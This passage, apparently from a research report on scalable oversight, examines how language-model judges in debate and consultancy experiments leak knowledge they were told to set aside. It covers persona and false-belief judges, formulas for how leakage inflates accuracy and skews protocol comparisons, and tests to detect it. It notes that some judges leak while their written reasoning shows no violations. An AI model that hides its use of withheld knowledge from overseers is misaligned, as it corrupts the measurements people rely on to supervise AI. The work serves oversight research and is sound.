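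The bias also appeared when models judged debates. Zahraei and colleagues took 200 claims, half misinformation and half harmful stereotypes, and wrote speeches with the same structure for both sides. They swapped the order of the speakers to rule out a preference for whoever spoke first or second. On the harmful claims, the debater on the true side scored 2.22 points higher with Gemma-2-9B as judge, 2.05 with GPT-4o Mini, 0.62 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.36 with OLMo-3 7B. In an oversight experiment, a verdict for the true side would count as correct even though that side had not argued better.

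Asking for explicit reasoning made the bias worse in 40% of conditions across debates, essay grading and fact-checking. OLMo's preference for the true side of a debate rose from 0.36 to 2.86 points, and it explained its ratings by factual accuracy instead of the structure of the speeches. Most of these judges are small or from 2024, so the size of the bias may be different in current models.

### Belief bias and leaked knowledge

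Psychologists call a similar tendency in people *belief bias*. In 1983 experiments on syllogisms (short arguments with two premises and a conclusion), people judging whether the conclusion followed from the premises were swayed by whether they found it believable. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found that language models were better at judging whether a conclusion followed than whether it was plausible. Models can therefore keep the two apart in some tasks, though persuasiveness has no fixed rules like those of logic.

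Knowledge leakage occurs when the judge uses something it is supposed not to know, such as the record of an obscure food additive. Belief bias is a different error, in which the judge mistakes its agreement with a conclusion for the quality of the argument. This can happen even when the judge is allowed to hold the belief. Most laypeople know that drinking bleach doesn't cure COVID-19, so a model playing a layperson perfectly would know it too, and could still overrate a bad argument against drinking bleach.

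Leaked knowledge is usually true, so it tends to push a judge towards the correct answer, but a belief from training can be false, as the Anvik experiment shows, and then it pushes the judge towards the wrong one. Hiding a document from the judge prevents the document's contents from leaking, but the judge may still favour whichever conclusion sounds right to it.

In a chemistry debate, the experimenter can't tell from a verdict whether the judge recalled a fact or overrated an argument it agreed with.

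Telling the judge to set its views aside probably fails for both facts and opinions, for the same reason that an earlier date in the prompt failed in Qian and colleagues' experiment. The instruction doesn't specify what someone without the fact or opinion would choose, so the judge relies on its sense of what is plausible, which already reflects what it knows and believes.

Judges do better if they have something definite to use instead, but they can still fail. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told judges to grade answers only by whether they matched a reference answer, then replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. GPT-4o's grading accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 50%, and the judges often rejected answers that matched the wrong reference. When the new reference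 was an answer the judge believed, accuracy hardly changed, so the judges understood the task. Detailed instructions, worked examples and prompts for step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem.

GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same questions, so a strong recent model can grade against its own knowledge when the prompt includes the answer to grade by, but an instruction to judge a chemistry debate as a novice doesn't include one.

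## Debate judges given a persona or a false belief

A prompt can't list everything a chemistry novice doesn't know, but it can state one specific false belief, and that belief often determines which answer the judge should give. Two debate experiments come close to testing this kind of pretence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the researchers assigned model judges a true or a false belief about a technology. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave model judges the background and COVID-19 opinions of real people. Both studies also had people judge debates on the same questions.

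Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, gave only the debaters a description of the judge's persona. They told the judge itself to stay objective, so that no assigned belief would bias its verdicts.

### Ten technologies and two beliefs about each

The researchers in the first study picked ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. For each topic they wrote a true general statement, a false one, and ten narrower questions (100 in all), each with a true and a false answer. No outside expert checked the statements.

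The false answers follow from the false general statement. In the supersonic aircraft example, the false statement is that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. One of the narrower questions is about US policy in the 1970s. The true answer is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false answer is that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that supersonic flight wasn't viable. Anyone who accepts the false general statement should pick the false answer, because there could have been no market to constrain.

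Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each debater had to argue from the general statement behind its answer. Every judge chose an answer and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after reading the debate. The first choice serves as a no-transcript baseline.

For the human part of the study, the researchers recruited 507 participants online and told them not to look anything up. Each participant first said which of the two general statements they thought was correct. The researchers called those who chose the true one *grounded* and the others *erroneous*, and randomly discarded surplus answers to keep the two groups roughly equal in size. The five conditions were consultancy, debate, debate followed by a question on a different subtopic, and two in which participants discussed the debate with other judges.

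In the main result, the accuracy of the 92 people in the plain debate condition rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). The other four groups began between 50% and 52%, so some of this 16-point rise may be due to chance in who ended up in this group. Two of those groups also read a debate and answered the same question again before any discussion. Pooling them with the 92 gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. About ten points is probably a better estimate of debate's effect here. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51% to 49%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

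Because the models already knew most of the answers, the researchers put a general statement in each judge's system prompt. The statement was true in half the runs and false in the other half. The prompt told the judge to answer authentically from that perspective, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The researchers concede that a judge may find that these instructions conflict, so some of the results may reflect how a model resolves the conflict rather than a change of belief.

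The table shows accuracy before and after debate. The row for people sorts them by the general statement they chose.

| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | n/a | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
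| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Of the five models in the table, only GPT-5.2 changed significantly when it had no assigned belief (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's fall was not significant (p = .068).

### Misinformed models and misinformed people

Assigning a false belief greatly changed the models' first answers. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85% of the questions correctly with no assigned belief and 13% with a false one. Stored knowledge could have decided at most about a fifth of any model's verdicts before the debate, even if it produced every remaining correct answer. Judged by first answers alone, the false-belief instruction worked much better than most of the cutoff instructions.

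It probably worked because the false belief nearly gives the judge the answer, as a cutoff instruction does on a yes-or-no question. The judge only has to infer which of two statements fits the belief.

But these judges weren't ignorant or unsure. Someone who knows nothing about a topic, and finds two statements equally plausible, should pick the right one about half the time. The models with a false belief picked it between 4% and 18% of the time. Averaging the true-belief and false-belief runs gives about 50% for every model, and the researchers remark that their belief-conditioned judges ended close to human accuracy. The design almost guarantees an average near 50%, because half the judges had a belief that pointed to the right answer and half had one that pointed to the wrong answer.

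People's general beliefs influenced their specific answers much less than the models' did. Across all five human conditions, people who chose the false general statement answered about 30% of the specific questions correctly before reading anything, and people who chose the true one answered about 65% correctly. The difference is 35 points, compared with 78 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many participants had probably never thought about these topics and guessed at the general statement. The researchers chose unfamiliar topics partly to study people with weak beliefs. In the plain debate condition, people with a false belief gave their first answers an average confidence of 61, while the models with a false belief averaged between 77 and 96.

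Rahman and colleagues found the same thing with human judges on a subject people had strong opinions about. They compared people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 with sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Before any debate, the first group judged specific claims about the disease with 64% accuracy and the sceptics with 62%. These claims didn't follow from the general beliefs as directly as the technology questions did. Still, a model playing a sceptic would be a poor imitation if its opinions led it to get nearly every claim wrong.

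Debate also affected misinformed people and misinformed models differently. Among the people, 29% switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% switched the other way. With only 45 people in the group, that improvement isn't significant on its own after correction. GPT-5.2 got worse, with 14% of its verdicts switching from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. Claude Sonnet 4 also moved towards the false answer, but the shift was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved towards the truth but were still much less accurate than the people.

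A debate on the supersonic question suggests a reason. One debater points out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A person who had vaguely assumed that supersonic airliners never entered service may remember Concorde and change their mind. A model with the false belief in its prompt already had this information when it gave its first answer, so the reminder adds nothing. The other debater's speech does add something, because it repeats the belief the model is supposed to hold and shows how to defend it. The researchers similarly suggest that debate helps more when it supplies information the judge lacks than when it has to overturn a belief.

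The condition with a second subtopic fits this explanation. In that condition, judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy with a false belief fell from 15% to 6%, so the debate seems to have strengthened the role in general. Accuracy among people with a false belief rose from 31% to 48%.

The judges' confidence may still reflect a little of the models' own knowledge. The researchers also ran panels of several model judges, each with an assigned belief, and analysed how sure the judges were after the debate. Judges were 10 points more confident in answers that matched their assigned belief, controlling for correctness, and 3.5 points more confident in correct answers, controlling for whether they matched the belief. The 3.5 points could come from stored knowledge affecting a judge that stayed in role or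 from the honest debater having better arguments, and the data don't show which.

### Describing a character or stating the belief

The strong models received their beliefs only through the system prompt. The researchers also compared other ways of inducing a belief in three small open models. One added a persona with five random demographic attributes, such as religion, gender and political affiliation. Another, *persona capping*, changed the model's activations directly.

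To do this, the researchers had each model answer 50 science questions in the role of various characters and recorded its activations. Subtracting the average activations of the model's ordinary answers gave a direction, *v*, that represents the character. While the model judged, they stopped its activations, *h*, from falling below a minimum, *τ*, along that direction:

new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

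The product *h*·*v* measures how strongly the activations express the character. If it is below *τ*, the formula raises it to *τ*; otherwise the minimum is zero and the activations stay the same. The researchers applied this in eight neighbouring layers.

They chose the characters by guessing what such people would know. The characters for the true beliefs included physicists and astronomers, and those for the false beliefs included someone afraid of flying and a religious pessimist. The true beliefs also got a "science layperson", so they expected this character to be well informed even though it was the one most like the novice that oversight experimenters want.

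The table shows the accuracy of judges with an induced false belief, before and after debate. The first row shows the same model without an induced belief.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing induced | 74% → 63% | 68% → 59% | 72% → 48% |
| Capping alone | 66% → 63% | 63% → 54% | 23% → 35% |
| Belief in the prompt | 25% → 33% | 45% → 14% | 11% → 18% |
| Belief and capping | 21% → 38% | 38% → 8% | 7% → 19% |
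| Belief and persona | 25% → 25% | 36% → 6% | 13% → 14% |
| All three | 24% → 29% | 31% → 4% | 0% → 18% |

Llama and Qwen kept most of their knowledge when the researchers induced only a character. Llama answered 66% of the questions correctly as an uninformed character, compared with 74% as itself. Stating the false belief cut its accuracy to 25%, and adding demographic details to the belief changed nothing. Gemma looks like an exception because capping seems to have damaged its knowledge in general. Its well-informed characters also did worse than the unmodified model (62% compared with 72%).

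Across all three models, judges chose the answer that fitted the intended belief 58% of the time with capping alone, and between 76% and 79% of the time with each method that stated the belief. The methods that stated it did not differ significantly from one another. An experimenter who describes a layperson without saying what the layperson believes is therefore relying on the weaker part of the prompt, at least with small models. The researchers didn't test such descriptions on the strong models.

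The figures after debate are less informative, because these models strongly favoured whichever argument came first. When the prompt stated the true belief, Gemma chose correctly 72% of the time if the correct argument came first and 20% of the time if it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 did not show this preference. If a small judge moves towards the truth after a debate, the reason may only be that it read the correct argument first.

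### Personas that scored higher than people

Rahman and colleagues used 121 claims about COVID-19 that fact-checkers had checked against scientific papers and marked true or false. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, citing web pages that the researchers had collected, some reliable and some not. Judges could question the debaters but couldn't open the sources.

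The researchers surveyed 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half of them sceptics. After the consultancy sessions, they kept 51 for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The human judges were therefore better than a random sample, and they had practised. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

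The model judges were GPT-4o, given a persona copied from one of these people. The persona listed the person's age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, followed by their answers to 13 yes-or-no questions, such as whether hydroxychloroquine is an effective treatment. In one version the debaters also saw the persona and could tailor their arguments to it. Default judges had no persona.

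| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, known to the debaters | 78.5% |

Rahman and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that persona judges could help supervise advanced models. But if a persona is meant to imitate a person, a perfect imitation would have scored 70%. The extra eight points may well come from knowledge leakage, since GPT-4o learned a lot about COVID-19 in training and the prompt only told it what its character thinks.

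The default judges' results suggest that leakage isn't the full explanation. If it were, GPT-4o without a persona should do at least as well as a model playing a role, since it has the same knowledge and is free to use it. Instead, it scored almost exactly what people scored. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites Rahman and colleagues as also finding that default judges ended up more accurate than humans, but the GPT-4o figures here show a tie. In its own experiment, the proprietary default judges clearly beat people, finishing between 79% and 96% against 58%, but the three small open models finished between 48% and 63%.

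Another possible explanation is that the persona prompt also contained stricter rules about evidence. It told the judge to count evidence as verified only if it came with both a highlighted point and a web address, to challenge claims without a proper citation, and to note any significant claim that lacked evidence. The default prompt called the judge an expert and asked it, more loosely, to consider how well the debaters used their sources. Rahman and colleagues report that reliable sources were plentiful, while misinformation often took targeted searches to find. A judge that presses for evidence would then tend to favour the true side, whatever its persona.

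Leakage is still possible, because GPT-4o may have known more than the 69.8% accuracy reflects. If the debates misled the default GPT-4o judge, as they often misled the GPT-4 judge in Khan and colleagues' first tests, it could have scored above 70% without them, and a persona judge that paid less attention to the debaters could have recovered some of the difference from memory. Settling this would require the persona judge's verdict on each claim before the debate. The human judges gave one, but in the published prompts, the model judges are asked for a verdict only after the last round.

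The persona judges also didn't decide much like the people they copied. Rahman and colleagues gave the model judges the same claims and debates as their human counterparts and counted how often the two reached the same verdict. In debates, the default judge agreed with the person 67.9% of the time and the persona judge 66.1%. For sceptics, agreement was lower with the persona (64.8%) than without it (70.4%). In consultancy, though, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

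Some agreement is inevitable between two judges who are both usually right. If their mistakes are unrelated, and their accuracies are *a* and *b*, they should agree this often:

expected agreement = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

Based on accuracy alone, a person with 70.1% accuracy would agree with the default judge (69.8%) on 58% of claims and with a persona judge (78.5%) on 61%. Actual agreement was about 10 points higher than this for the default judge and about 5 points higher for the persona judge. These estimates are rough because they assume that the overall accuracies also hold for the claims in the agreement test. But they suggest that the persona made GPT-4o more accurate without making its mistakes resemble those of the person in its prompt. Oversight experiments need that resemblance because the judge stands in for someone who can be misled.

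### The comparison neither study makes

Neither study compares a strong model feigning ignorance with a judge that lacks the knowledge on the same debates. The judges who had not read Khan and colleagues' stories were ignorant of them, but none of the judges in that experiment were pretending to be. In these two studies, all the model judges had learned about the subject in training, and the human judges differ from the models in how they reason as well as in what they know.

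The closest match is a condition in the first study in which one person discussed a debate with two model judges, one with a true belief and one with a false belief. Before the debate, the false-belief models answered 22% of the questions correctly and the people with a false belief 33%. After it, the figures were 33% and 40%, a smaller gap than in the main experiment. During the discussion, the models' accuracy fell to 24% and the people's rose to 42%. The models' average confidence stayed above 84 throughout, although they were never right more than a third of the time. The people's confidence rose significantly, from 61 to 73. Only the true-belief models' accuracy changed significantly, so the other changes in accuracy may be noise.

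These debates compare two kinds of misinformed judge. The human judges arrived with beliefs they had chosen, sometimes by guessing, while the researchers wrote the model judges' beliefs for them. Most oversight experiments instead assume a judge who has no view and needs the arguments to form one.

The lack of a judge that had never learned the subject matters most when a verdict changes from wrong to right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a false belief, made that change in 40 of its 198 verdicts. The honest debater may have persuaded it, as the prompt allowed. Or the model may have known the right answer all along and treated the debate as permission to return to it. The verdicts would look the same in both cases. A judge that had never learned the subject would have no such answer to return to, so the experimenter could credit the debate.

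## How leakage distorts accuracy and comparisons between protocols

A simple formula shows how much a judge could distort an oversight experiment's results by basing verdicts on knowledge it was told to set aside. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

### Observed and true accuracy

Let *L* be the leakage rate, the share of verdicts that withheld knowledge settles. Let *k* be the accuracy of those verdicts, which is usually high because most of what a capable model remembers is true. The arguments settle the other verdicts, with accuracy *t*. This is the *true accuracy*, the score of a judge that reasons just as well but really lacks the knowledge, and it is what the experimenter wants to measure. The experimenter sees only the mixture:

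observed accuracy = *L* × *k* + (1 − *L*) × *t*

Subtracting *t* gives the amount by which leakage inflates the score:

inflation = *L* × (*k* − *t*)

Suppose a judge bases 40 of every 100 verdicts on knowledge it was told not to use, and 95% of those are right. The arguments alone would lead it to the right answer 65% of the time. It then gets 38 verdicts right from knowledge and 39 of the other 60 right from the arguments. Its measured accuracy is 77%, 12 points too high, and almost half of its correct verdicts relied on that knowledge.

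The inflation is largest when the arguments help least. The table keeps *L* at 40% and *k* at 95%.

| True accuracy | Observed accuracy | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 18 points |
| 65% | 77% | 12 points |
| 80% | 86% | 6 points |
| 95% | 95% | 0 points |

A protocol whose arguments leave a real novice guessing would therefore seem to produce a judge who is right two thirds of the time.

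### The same scores from different truths

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. With *k* still at 95%, any of the following situations would produce those scores.

| Real situation | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Debate is better by 10 points | 70% true accuracy, 40% leakage | 60% true accuracy, 40% leakage |
| The protocols are equally good | 65% true accuracy, 50% leakage | 65% true accuracy, 30% leakage |
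| Debate is worse by 10 points | 60% true accuracy, 57% leakage | 70% true accuracy, 16% leakage |

Running more questions would make the experimenter surer of the 80% and the 74%, but would not show which situation produced them. Rearranging the formula separates the two sources of an observed difference:

observed difference = (1 − average *L*) × true difference + difference in *L* × (*k* − average *t*)

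The first part is the real protocol effect, which leakage shrinks. The second part comes only from unequal leakage. At an average true accuracy of 65%, each 10-point difference in leakage rate adds 3 points to the observed difference. When debate is really 10 points worse, the real effect contributes about −6 points and the unequal leakage about +12, so debate appears 6 points better.

### Arguments as reminders

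The judge has the same knowledge and instructions in both protocols, but its leakage rate might still differ, possibly because arguments prompt it to recall information it was told to ignore.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested how related facts affect recall. They took the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had mentioned while reasoning about a question, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and showed the model the rest with its reasoning turned off. The model recalled the answer more often with these facts than with meaningless filler of similar length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, for example, it named the seventh king after seeing filler but the right one after seeing a list of the earlier kings. Someone who knows nothing about Nepal could use that list only to rule out the earlier kings.

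A debate transcript contains many related facts, and one of the two debaters always defends the right answer, whereas half of the consultancy transcripts argue only for a wrong one. False facts may hinder recall. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model answered 41.4% of the questions in one factual test correctly when every checkable fact in its reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

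*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much knowledge a reminder could help a model recall. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the text leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those stored facts. The models were recalling answers and had not been told to act ignorant, so the link to debate judges is an inference.

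An experimenter looking for questions that a judge can't answer would probably choose obscure ones, where a reminder can most improve the judge's recall. But a debate judge only has to recognise the right answer, and Calderon and colleagues also found that models can recognise answers they can't produce, so the judge may need less reminding.

Leakage could also affect accuracy differently across protocols because they leave the judge more or less sure. For example, a faint memory might multiply the odds of the right answer by 1.5. If a balanced debate has left the judge at 45% for the right answer, the memory raises this to 55% and changes the verdict. If an unopposed consultant has lowered the judge's confidence in the right answer to 20%, the memory raises it to only 27%, and the judge still gets the question wrong.

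Some features of consultancy could increase leakage instead. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, judges questioned the consultant but only read the debates. A judge that knows chemistry can ask a question that a dishonest consultant can't answer well and that a novice wouldn't know to ask. An experimenter therefore can't assume that leakage favours debate, only that it may differ between the two protocols.

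Whether the judge reasons before its verdict could also matter. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning let models trained to reason recover 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly. Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step either lowered their accuracy or made no significant difference. They suspect that the weaker judges' own reasoning led them to disregard better reasoning from the debaters. If so, a judge that reasons at length may rely less on the transcript and more on its own reasoning, so the experimenter would have to keep the amount of reasoning the same in every protocol.

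### Why leakage doesn't cancel out

If leakage adds the same amount to both protocols' scores, it cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one from the other, so it doesn't affect the comparison. One might expect the amounts to be equal because the same leaky judge rules on both protocols.

Leakage inflates accuracy by an amount that depends on true accuracy, so even with equal leakage, the worse protocol gains more. At a leakage rate of 40%, a consultancy with 60% true accuracy gains 14 points and a debate with 70% gains 10, so debate's lead shrinks from 10 points to 6. Detecting the smaller lead takes about twice as many questions. At a leakage rate of 80%, the lead would be only 2 points, and the experimenter would probably conclude that debate makes no difference.

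Kenton and colleagues saw something like this shrinkage with judges that were free to use their own knowledge. They rated five debaters, three of them weaker models, by how often each persuaded a Gemini Pro 1.5 judge. When the judge could not see the article, the ratings were spread out, and the judge's verdicts were more accurate with better debaters. On questions with no article to hide, the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less. They suggest that the judge depends more on the debaters when they have information it can't get elsewhere. A judge that secretly relies on its own knowledge should be similarly unresponsive to the quality of the arguments.

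In a more careful version of the reply, the experimenter subtracts the judge's score without a transcript. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes this baseline as a control for what judges already know, which lets researchers credit any improvement to the debate. The subtraction works only if the transcript doesn't change the leakage rate. Suppose the arguments are worthless, so true accuracy is 50% with or without them, but reading them raises leakage from 20% to 50%. The judge would score 59% without a transcript and 72.5% with one, even though a human novice would gain nothing from the same debate.

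When the leakage rate really is the same with and without a transcript, one measure does cancel it: the performance gap recovered, a protocol's share of the distance from naive to expert judge. If the expert is the same model openly using its knowledge, with accuracy *k*, and *n* is the accuracy of a truly ignorant judge without arguments, then leakage multiplies the top and bottom of the ratio by the same amount:

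observed gap recovered = [(1 − *L*) × (*t* − *n*)] / [(1 − *L*) × (*k* − *n*)] = (*t* − *n*) / (*k* − *n*)

With 40% leakage, a naive judge scores 68% instead of 50%, and a judge with 65% true accuracy scores 77%. The gap recovered is one third with either the observed scores (9/27) or the true ones (15/45). In the worthless-arguments example, however, the observed gap recovered would be 37.5% and the true one zero.

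### Conclusions that leakage damages

**Resistance to deception.** Leakage especially distorts estimates of how often a judge believes a false argument. Suppose a dishonest consultant fools an ignorant judge 60% of the time. If leaked knowledge settles 40 of every 100 verdicts and is right 95% of the time, the consultant fools the judge on only 2 of those 40 and on 36 of the other 60. The judge therefore appears to be fooled 38% of the time. A developer who relied on that figure would expect human supervisors to catch most lies, when they would actually miss 60% of them.

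*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that accepting a wrong answer in training teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. In the three model pairs where debate helped, it lowered the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. These judges were not pretending to be ignorant. If they had been, with 40% leakage in both protocols, a true reduction of 10 points would have been measured as 6.

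Leakage can also distort measures other than accuracy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that judge accuracy is a poor way to compare protocols, partly because they differ in how much information they give the judge. It proposes the *agent score difference*, the extra reward an AI system gets for arguing for the true answer instead of the false one. This measure uses the judge's probabilities, but acceptance rates show the effect of leakage more simply. If a truly ignorant judge accepts an honest consultant's answer 90% of the time and a dishonest one's 60% of the time, honesty has a 30-point advantage. With 40% leakage, the rates become 92% and 38%, and the advantage appears to be 54 points.

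**Trends with judge strength.** Stronger models usually know more, so their scores as judges can rise even if they are no better at weighing arguments. Suppose two judges both have 65% true accuracy. The weaker one has 20% leakage and its leaked knowledge is right 85% of the time, so it scores 69%. The stronger one has 50% leakage and its leaked knowledge is right 97% of the time, so it scores 81%.

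Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured such a trend. They had models of different ability judge debates and rated each on the Elo scale used in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts who wins. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with their general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed flat. They call this promising, because a good overseer might succeed even against very persuasive systems. They also used such trends to estimate how often a chain of models, each overseeing a stronger one, would succeed. For debate, they estimated 51.7% when the final system's general rating was 400 points above the first overseer's.

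Judges' growing knowledge could explain part of the rise on TruthfulQA, but probably not all of it, because they also improved on PrOntoQA, a formal logic test where remembered facts help little. A version of this experiment with judges told to act ignorant would be harder to interpret, because leaked knowledge would be counted as oversight skill. If leakage raised a win rate from 65% to 77%, the judge's apparent lead on the Elo scale would nearly double, from about 108 points to about 210.

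Leakage could make a judge's confidence look like a much better guide to accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time, and those who gave a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time. If the 40% of a leaky judge's verdicts that came from knowledge were also its most confident, an experimenter who kept only those would measure 95% accuracy.

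Researchers use model judges partly to predict how a protocol would work with people, and leakage can make even the direction of the prediction wrong. A judge that can already answer most questions correctly has more accuracy to lose than one that starts near chance. In the same study, consultancy lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 with no assigned belief from 84.4% to 76.6%, while the accuracy of the people, who started near chance, barely changed. Debate helped only the people. Claude was not pretending to be ignorant in these runs, but a pretending judge that leaks heavily would behave more like Claude than like the people.

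### Conclusions that may survive

If the leakage rate on each question is the same in both protocols, and the real effect has the same sign on every question, then the observed difference has the right sign but is too small. If either condition fails, the sign can be wrong. Leakage varies between subjects, as *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found for business and politics, so averaging gives more weight to the questions where the judge leaks least.

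For example, suppose half the questions are on well-known subjects with 70% leakage, where the true effect of debate is +10 points. The other half are on obscure subjects with 10% leakage, where the true effect is −6 points. The true average effect is +2 points, but the observed effects are +3 and −5.4 points, which average −1.2, so debate appears to hurt overall. Reporting the results by subject would show that debate helps on the well-known subjects and hurts on the obscure ones.

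Large differences between protocols are also less likely than small ones to come from leakage alone. If the true difference were zero and average true accuracy were 65%, a 20-point lead would require leakage rates that differ by 67 points, which is unlikely for the same judge on the same questions. A 6-point lead would require a difference of only 20 points, which is much more plausible.

Leakage casts less doubt on findings that a judge does badly than on findings that it does well. If a leaky judge still believes a dishonest consultant 38% of the time, a truly ignorant one probably believes it at least as often, as long as the leaked knowledge is mostly correct. An experiment in which a protocol fails even with a leaky judge is therefore still useful.

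### Where the formula is too simple

The formula assumes that either the judge's knowledge or the arguments alone determine each verdict. Real judges probably combine the two, as in the faint memory example, where the same memory changed one verdict but not the other. If so, the leakage rate depends partly on how evenly matched the arguments were, and a rate measured with one protocol may not hold for another.

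The formula also assumes that the judge leaks equally often whether the arguments are helping or misleading it. That is false if honest arguments prompt recall. Suppose a judge leaks on 50% of verdicts with an honest consultant and 10% with a dishonest one, for an average of 30%. Its true accuracy is 90% with the honest consultant and 40% with the dishonest one, for an average of 65%. Putting these averages into the formula gives an observed accuracy of 74%. Calculating the two cases separately gives 92.5% and 45.5%, which average 69%, because most of the leakage happens where the judge would usually have been right anyway. A debate with the same true accuracy and 50% leakage would score 80%, so its false lead over consultancy would be 11 points instead of the 6 that the formula gives.

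Leaked knowledge can also be wrong. On a question about a common misconception, a judge that relies on its training may pick the popular error, and *k* could be below *t* or even below 50%. Leakage then lowers the observed accuracy. Overacting also lowers it, because the judge uses its knowledge to avoid the right answer. If a judge with 65% true accuracy overacted on 10% of its verdicts and got only 5% of those right, it would score 59%. Ordinary leakage and overacting in the same experiment could offset each other, so an observed accuracy that matches that of human novices doesn't prove that the judge was ignorant.

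## Tests that reveal leakage in a judge

A judge that leaks knowledge and a judge that has none can get the same score in a debate experiment, so the experimenter has to test situations where the two would behave differently. Suppose the experimenter tells a strong model that it is a layperson who never studied chemistry, then has it judge chemistry debates with two possible answers. The table lists five tests in the order one would run them, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources.

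| What the judge gets | If it is truly ignorant | If it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| The question and both answers, no arguments | Right about half the time | Right more often |
| The same questions with the instruction removed | The instructed score stays near chance, however high this one is | The instructed score is partway up to this one |
| Debates about real subjects and about matching invented ones | Equally accurate on both | More accurate on the real ones |
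| Arguments for the wrong answer only, or a passage with a fact altered | Follows them as often as it would on an invented subject | Resists more often |
| Debates that real novices also judge | Similar doubts and similar mistakes | Surer, and often right where the honest side argued badly |

### Asking the judge

Asking the judge whether it knows any chemistry is easy, but a "no" is little evidence of ignorance. When Lee and colleagues told personas that they had never heard of an item, the personas denied knowing it every time, yet on average they still rated real items with good records above invented ones.

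Reading the judge's reasons is more useful, but it can only reveal leakage, not rule it out. If the judge relies on a chemical fact that neither debater mentioned and that a layperson wouldn't know, its knowledge has leaked. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* gives an example from forecasting, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to use only knowledge from before 2023. It was certain that a new country would join NATO that year, and its reasoning noted that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the accession. A reader would catch this. But the reasoning models in the same study wrote reasons with almost no visible violations, and their forecasts leaked the most. An experimenter should therefore read a sample of the judge's reasons and count any open violation as proof of leakage, but should not treat a clean sample as evidence of ignorance.

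### The question without the arguments

The experimenter gives the judge the question and the two answers, with the same instruction and layout as in the real experiment but no transcript. The layout matters because some models in Zhang's role-play scenes kept a secret in one layout and revealed it in another. The judge has to pick an answer, but a model playing a layperson may reply that it can't know, and the experimenter should count such refusals separately. The experimenter should also run each question a second time with the answers swapped, since many models favour one position.

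Khan and colleagues' naive judge is a test of this kind, and *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* includes one as a standard condition. The judges' first answers in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* serve the same purpose.

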